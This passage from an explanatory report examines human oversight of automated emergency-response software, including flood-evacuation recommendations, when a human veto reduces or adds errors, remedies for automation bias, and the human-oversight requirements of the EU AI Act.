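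People can still be responsible for a failure that many others contributed to. The regional office could be accountable for the threshold even if the manager should also have phoned someone by the river. Recording who approved the threshold helps investigators separate these contributions, but they also need a record of what the software recommended and what the manager knew at the time.

### Fear of blame

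Officials who expect blame may follow software even when they think it is wrong. This claim is based on reasoning about their incentives, and the numbers that follow are only an illustration.

Suppose the software recommends staying, but the manager has heard about water in the drains and puts the chance of a flood at 20 percent. The town's threshold is 10 percent, so the manager should evacuate. The manager expects 10 units of blame for following the software if a flood comes, and 5 for overriding it to order an evacuation that proves unnecessary. The expected blame is:

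- Follow the software: 0.2 × 10 = 2
- Override it: 0.8 × 5 = 4

Following the software is safer for the manager but worse for the town. With these penalties, the manager is better off evacuating only when the chance of a flood exceeds 33 percent. The manager's threshold would match the town's if a missed flood brought nine times as much blame as an unnecessary evacuation, whatever the software recommended.

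The same fear can cause unnecessary evacuations. When the software recommends leaving, a manager who overrides it just before a flood has no excuse.

There is little evidence for this. The officials in Zhong and Xu's experiment may have wanted reasons they could defend, but the experiment did not test whether they would follow software against their own judgement.

Blame may also depend on what other towns do. A manager who follows the regional software and misses a flood can say that nine neighbouring towns did the same, a defence that isn't available to a manager who overrides the software and is wrong. Managers then have a reason to match each other's decisions, though matching does not itself benefit the public, much as in Morris and Shin's model. Ten towns could each have a local expert with independent knowledge of the river and still make the same mistake, because no manager wants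 to be the only one to act on a local expert's advice.

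## Dividing the work between people and machines

A manager who follows the software for fear of blame is a poor safeguard against its errors, even with full authority to override it. Before an agency relies on a person as a safeguard, it needs to know which functions that person can improve.

### Five questions for each function

The following procedure, which doesn't come from any single study, puts the main considerations in order. An agency would apply it separately to each function, because one system may measure the river, forecast the flood and send the warnings.

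1. How much time is there? If a review would do more harm through delay than it could prevent, people have to set the rules beforehand.
2. How often do the machine and the person make mistakes in a crisis? Error rates from ordinary days are a poor guide, and the fair comparison is with whoever will be on duty, who may be tired and out of practice.
3. What does each kind of error cost?
4. Can anyone undo the action? If so, the machine can act first and a person can correct it later.
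5. Does the person know anything the machine doesn't? Someone who only sees the software's own map has little to add.

| | Earthquake alert | Flood evacuation | Siting of treatment centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Seconds | Hours, sometimes days | Days |
| Machine's errors in a crisis | Underestimates some very large earthquakes | Unknown for record floods | Follow gaps in the case data |
| Costlier error | Missed alert | Missed flood | Too few beds in the worst district |
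| Can anyone undo it? | No, but staff can quickly correct a false alert | No | Partly, if some beds are still unassigned |
| What people may know | Nothing in time | Water in the drains, a blocked bridge | Which clinics have stopped reporting |

For the earthquake alert, the machine should handle all four stages. People still choose the thresholds, test the system on simulated large earthquakes and send corrections, but nobody should have to approve an alert.

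The river town's manager has time to decide and may have heard something from the people who live by the water, so the software should forecast and recommend, and the manager should choose. If nobody answers by the deadline, the software should order residents to leave, because a missed flood would do far more harm than an unnecessary evacuation. The hospital is an exception because moving patients is itself dangerous. The software should keep calling staff there until it reaches someone who can look at the ward.

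Responders have the most time when choosing sites for treatment centres, but the data may be very poor. In the West African Ebola records that Paulus and colleagues adapted for their experiment, up to 60 percent of the values on health facilities and their capacity were missing. A program should merge the files and list the gaps, and people who know the districts should choose the sites. They can make the decision easier to correct by holding back some beds until the next counts arrive. They should also agree in advance what result would lead them to place those beds elsewhere, since confirmation bias will make the first choice look better than it was.

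### Does a human veto make a system safe?

Letting a person overrule an automated system may not make it safer if that person often does so when the system is right. People often cite this ability to overrule the system when they defend automation.

Suppose the software is wrong in 5 of every 100 decisions. The manager catches half of these errors but also wrongly overrides 5 percent of the correct outputs. Each decision has only two options, so overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer.

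- Errors prevented: 0.5 × 5 = 2.5
- Errors added: 0.05 × 95 = 4.75

The manager's veto raises the total from 5 errors to 7.25 because right outputs outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1, while the manager is only ten times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one.

If e is the machine's error rate, c the share of errors the person catches and w the share of correct outputs they wrongly override, the veto reduces the number of errors only when

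w < c × e / (1 − e)

If the software is wrong 5 percent of the time and a manager catches half of its errors, the manager can wrongly override about 2.6 percent of the correct outputs (0.5 × 0.05 / 0.95) before the veto adds more errors than it removes. Even a manager who caught every error could wrongly override no more than 5.3 percent. A veto is most useful when the software is often wrong. If its error rate in a crisis were 20 percent, a manager who caught half the errors could wrongly override up to 12.5 percent of the correct outputs.

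This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. In the river town, however, an unnecessary evacuation adds a loss of 10 units, while a missed flood adds 90, because the town loses 100 instead of the 10 it would have lost by evacuating in time. The next table uses the same rates but separates the two kinds of advice.

| Per 100 decisions | Veto on advice to evacuate | Veto on advice to stay |
|---|---|---|
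| Errors the manager catches | 2.5 unnecessary evacuations | 2.5 missed floods |
| Loss prevented | 25 | 225 |
| Errors the manager adds | 4.75 missed floods | 4.75 unnecessary evacuations |
| Loss added | 427.5 | 47.5 |
| Net effect of the veto | 402.5 worse | 177.5 better |
| Break-even wrongful-override rate | 0.3% | 24% |

An equally skilled manager does serious harm by cancelling evacuations but a lot of good by ordering extra ones. This also holds for the town's original warning system, in which 31 percent of warnings are false and a flood follows 2.7 percent of evenings without a warning. If the manager catches half the system's errors and wrongly overrides 5 percent of its correct outputs, cancelling evacuations adds about 156 units of loss per 100 warnings, while ordering extra ones saves about 73 units per 100 evenings without a warning.

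The town could therefore let the manager order an evacuation alone, but require a second person to agree before anyone cancels one. The manager could reasonably cancel alone when they have specific evidence, such as a photograph of a log lying on the gauge, because they will then catch more errors and override fewer correct outputs than the rates in the table suggest.

Reviewing also takes time. A perfect reviewer would cancel all five unnecessary evacuations in every 100 recommended, saving 50 units. But the other 95 evacuations would have to wait for the review, and if the wait removed even 0.6 percent of their protection, the loss from the delay would exceed the 50 units saved.

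The rates of 50 and 5 percent are invented, and an agency would have to measure its own. It could do this in drills that mix wrong outputs with correct ones. It would need several hundred correct outputs to distinguish a wrongful-override rate of 5 percent from one of 2.6 percent, so one annual exercise with a dozen decisions would not be enough.

### Remedies and the time they take

Agencies can try to make people better overseers, but some of the remedies use time during the emergency itself.

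| Remedy | Time it costs |
|---|---|
| Asking for the person's judgement first | About 44 percent longer per decision in one experiment |
| Showing the probability beside the colour | A few seconds per area |
| Adjustable autonomy | Perhaps 15 to 30 minutes to catch up after a handover |
| Assigned challenger | Minutes to ask the questions, longer to fix what they reveal |
| Mindful debiasing | Nobody has measured it in a crisis |
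| Practice without the system | Slower work in ordinary storms |
| Simulation exercise | About half a day for each participant |

Asking for a judgement first has the best experimental support, because it reduced over-reliance on the AI in the alien puzzles, though without a clear gain in accuracy. It is also slower. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people working with timers took 56 seconds per puzzle when they answered before seeing the AI's advice, and 39 seconds when they saw it immediately. At the same ratio, the manager who could check 40 areas before a deadline would check only 28 by answering first. The method is best kept for a few important decisions where the person has separate information. It may also work less well for experts, who can pay less attention to advice after the effort of deciding alone, according to earlier research.

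The argument for showing probabilities rests mostly on the earlier arithmetic about red and green lights. Probabilities help only if they are reasonably accurate and the manager knows the right threshold, so the screen should show the threshold too.

Adjustable autonomy means changing the degree of automation to suit the situation. For example, the software might close roads by itself in ordinary rain, but only recommend closures when rain is heavier than any in its training data. This makes sense in principle because the software is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. But it gives the manager the hardest decisions at the height of a flood, and someone called in then may need as long to catch up as Bainbridge's plant operators, who came in 15 to 30 minutes early. The town could switch to recommendations as soon as the forecast looks unusual, but staff would then come in on many evenings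 when nothing happens. Switching is also a mistake if the manager would make more errors than the software, even when the software is doing badly.

An assigned challenger has the job of questioning the evidence. In The Hague, the decision-makers did this unprompted, but nobody fixed the gaps they exposed. By the third quarter of the hour, 35 percent of the discussion was about where to put the treatment centres. During the earlier analysis stage, one analyst had said it made no sense to start on the data with 20 minutes left. A challenger therefore needs the authority to delay the map until someone has merged the files, and needs to use that authority at the start.

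Paulus and colleagues also propose mindful debiasing, or paying deliberate attention to where information comes from and to one's own thinking. They cite research in which imagining alternatives to what happened reduced people's bias. But they did not test mindful debiasing themselves, and knowing about the gaps was not enough for their participants. People working to a deadline seem more likely to follow a fixed step, such as merging all files before drawing anything, than an instruction to be more aware.

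Regular practice without the software addresses Bainbridge's worry about fading skills, but no experiment has tested it on emergency managers. In the earlier example, the software gains the town 2 units when it works, loses 100 when it fails, and fails far more often in a crisis. If staff handled one in ten routine decisions by hand, the town would give up about 150 units per 1,000 decisions. It would still be better off overall if the practice reduced the loss from each failure to below about 77 units. The town would lose less if staff instead wrote down their own decision in an ordinary storm, then looked at the software's and followed whichever seemed better.

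Simulation exercises take more time, but they put nobody in danger. The first two stages in The Hague took about 57 hours of participants' time, not counting preparation. Because the organisers had planted the gaps, they knew exactly what each group had missed, which is rarely possible after a real epidemic. Paulus and colleagues recommend adding debiasing to the large exercises that relief organisations already hold every year. Researchers do not yet know whether people who practise this way do better in the next emergency.

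### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
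- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Human oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. For some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

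The AI Act names automation bias, and laws rarely name a cognitive bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. The Act requires providers to make it possible for users to be aware of the bias, but many causes of over-reliance, such as short deadlines and fear of blame, arise in the organisation that uses the system. Awareness may also not be enough to change what people do.

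People who can override a system can also override it when it is right, so a system could give its overseers every ability on the list and still produce more errors with them than without them. Halting in a safe state is also harder to define for an emergency service than for a factory machine. If staff stop the software that sorts emergency calls, the calls keep coming, so stopping is safe only if someone can still sort them by hand.

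The high-risk category includes software that classifies emergency calls, dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and software that triages emergency patients. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples of where the boundaries lie:

| System | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Ranks calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency and routes responders | High-risk |
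| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue, with a person deciding what to do | High-risk |
| Predicts a wildfire's path and dispatches crews, or clearly recommends where to send them | High-risk |
| Interprets flood or wildfire risk in advance to help a commander position crews | Exempt, because it only prepares an assessment that people will evaluate and confirm |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | Exempt |
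| Transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | Outside the category |
| Forecasts disasters, with no link to dispatch | Outside the category |

The river town's flood forecast would therefore probably fall outside this category, even though it may determine whether anyone evacuates. The examples do not cover software that recommends an evacuation order but sends no crews. The rules generally become stricter as a system gets closer to choosing an action. That is reasonable, but a forecast shown to the manager as a green light can do as much harm as a bad recommendation.

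Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, keeping a person involved does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that this is because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Human review matters more for the exemptions, which cover narrow or preparatory tasks.

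As of December 2026, none of these oversight duties applies yet. An amending regulation, which the law firm Cooley reports came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency calls, dispatch and triage
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products covered by Annex I

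Unfinished technical standards were one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily check whether human oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but cannot tell from the manual whether a tired dispatcher would press it at the right time. Drills that measure how many errors staff catch, and how many correct outputs they override, would come closer to testing this.

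### Will people always be needed?

One view is that human oversight becomes less useful as machines improve, and that keeping someone in the loop for reassurance will eventually cause deaths. The veto calculation partly supports this view. If the software were wrong once in 1,000 decisions and the manager caught half its errors, the veto would do more harm than good once the manager wrongly overrode more than one in 2,000 correct outputs. Few people working at midnight are that consistent. More automation also tends to improve routine performance, and a person who steps in can add delay as well as errors.

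A low error rate in routine decisions is weak evidence of how well software will perform in a record flood. Accuracy also doesn't settle questions of value, such as whether to send boats to a street or a hamlet.

In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) argue that people may continue to take part even alongside highly capable AI. Of the three grounds they distinguish, the technical one is that people can do or perceive things the machine cannot, such as taste a dish made from a recipe that software suggested. They concede that this ground may disappear as AI improves. The normative ground is that taking part has value in itself, because people learn from it or have to answer for the result, as a doctor does for a treatment. This ground lasts as long as people care about such things.

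They emphasize emergence most, meaning that in some tasks people don't fully know what they want until they see possible answers. For example, a person may begin by caring equally about quality and cost, then find that the available options all cost about the same and decide to put quality first. Even a highly capable machine couldn't have identified that final goal at the start, because the goal didn't exist yet.

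Something like this does happen in emergencies, such as when the fire commander gave up on the building to get everyone out, or when a manager drops the equal split of boat rescues after seeing how many fewer people it would save.

But the argument is theoretical, and it covers only goals that depend on the judgement of the people taking part. It is unclear how many crisis decisions involve such goals. The goal of an earthquake alert, for example, is clear long before an earthquake. A very capable machine might also have used the spread of the fire to predict that the commander would change goals, since getting people out was always going to matter more than the building.

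Even where the argument works, it supports involving people in comparing plans and deciding what matters, not having a person approve every output. Much of this comparing and deciding can happen before the emergency, with residents taking part. A town could also keep the manager's veto because it wants someone to answer for each decision. With the first set of rates above, this would add 2.25 errors per 100 decisions, and the residents who bear those errors should have a say in whether the veto is worth keeping.
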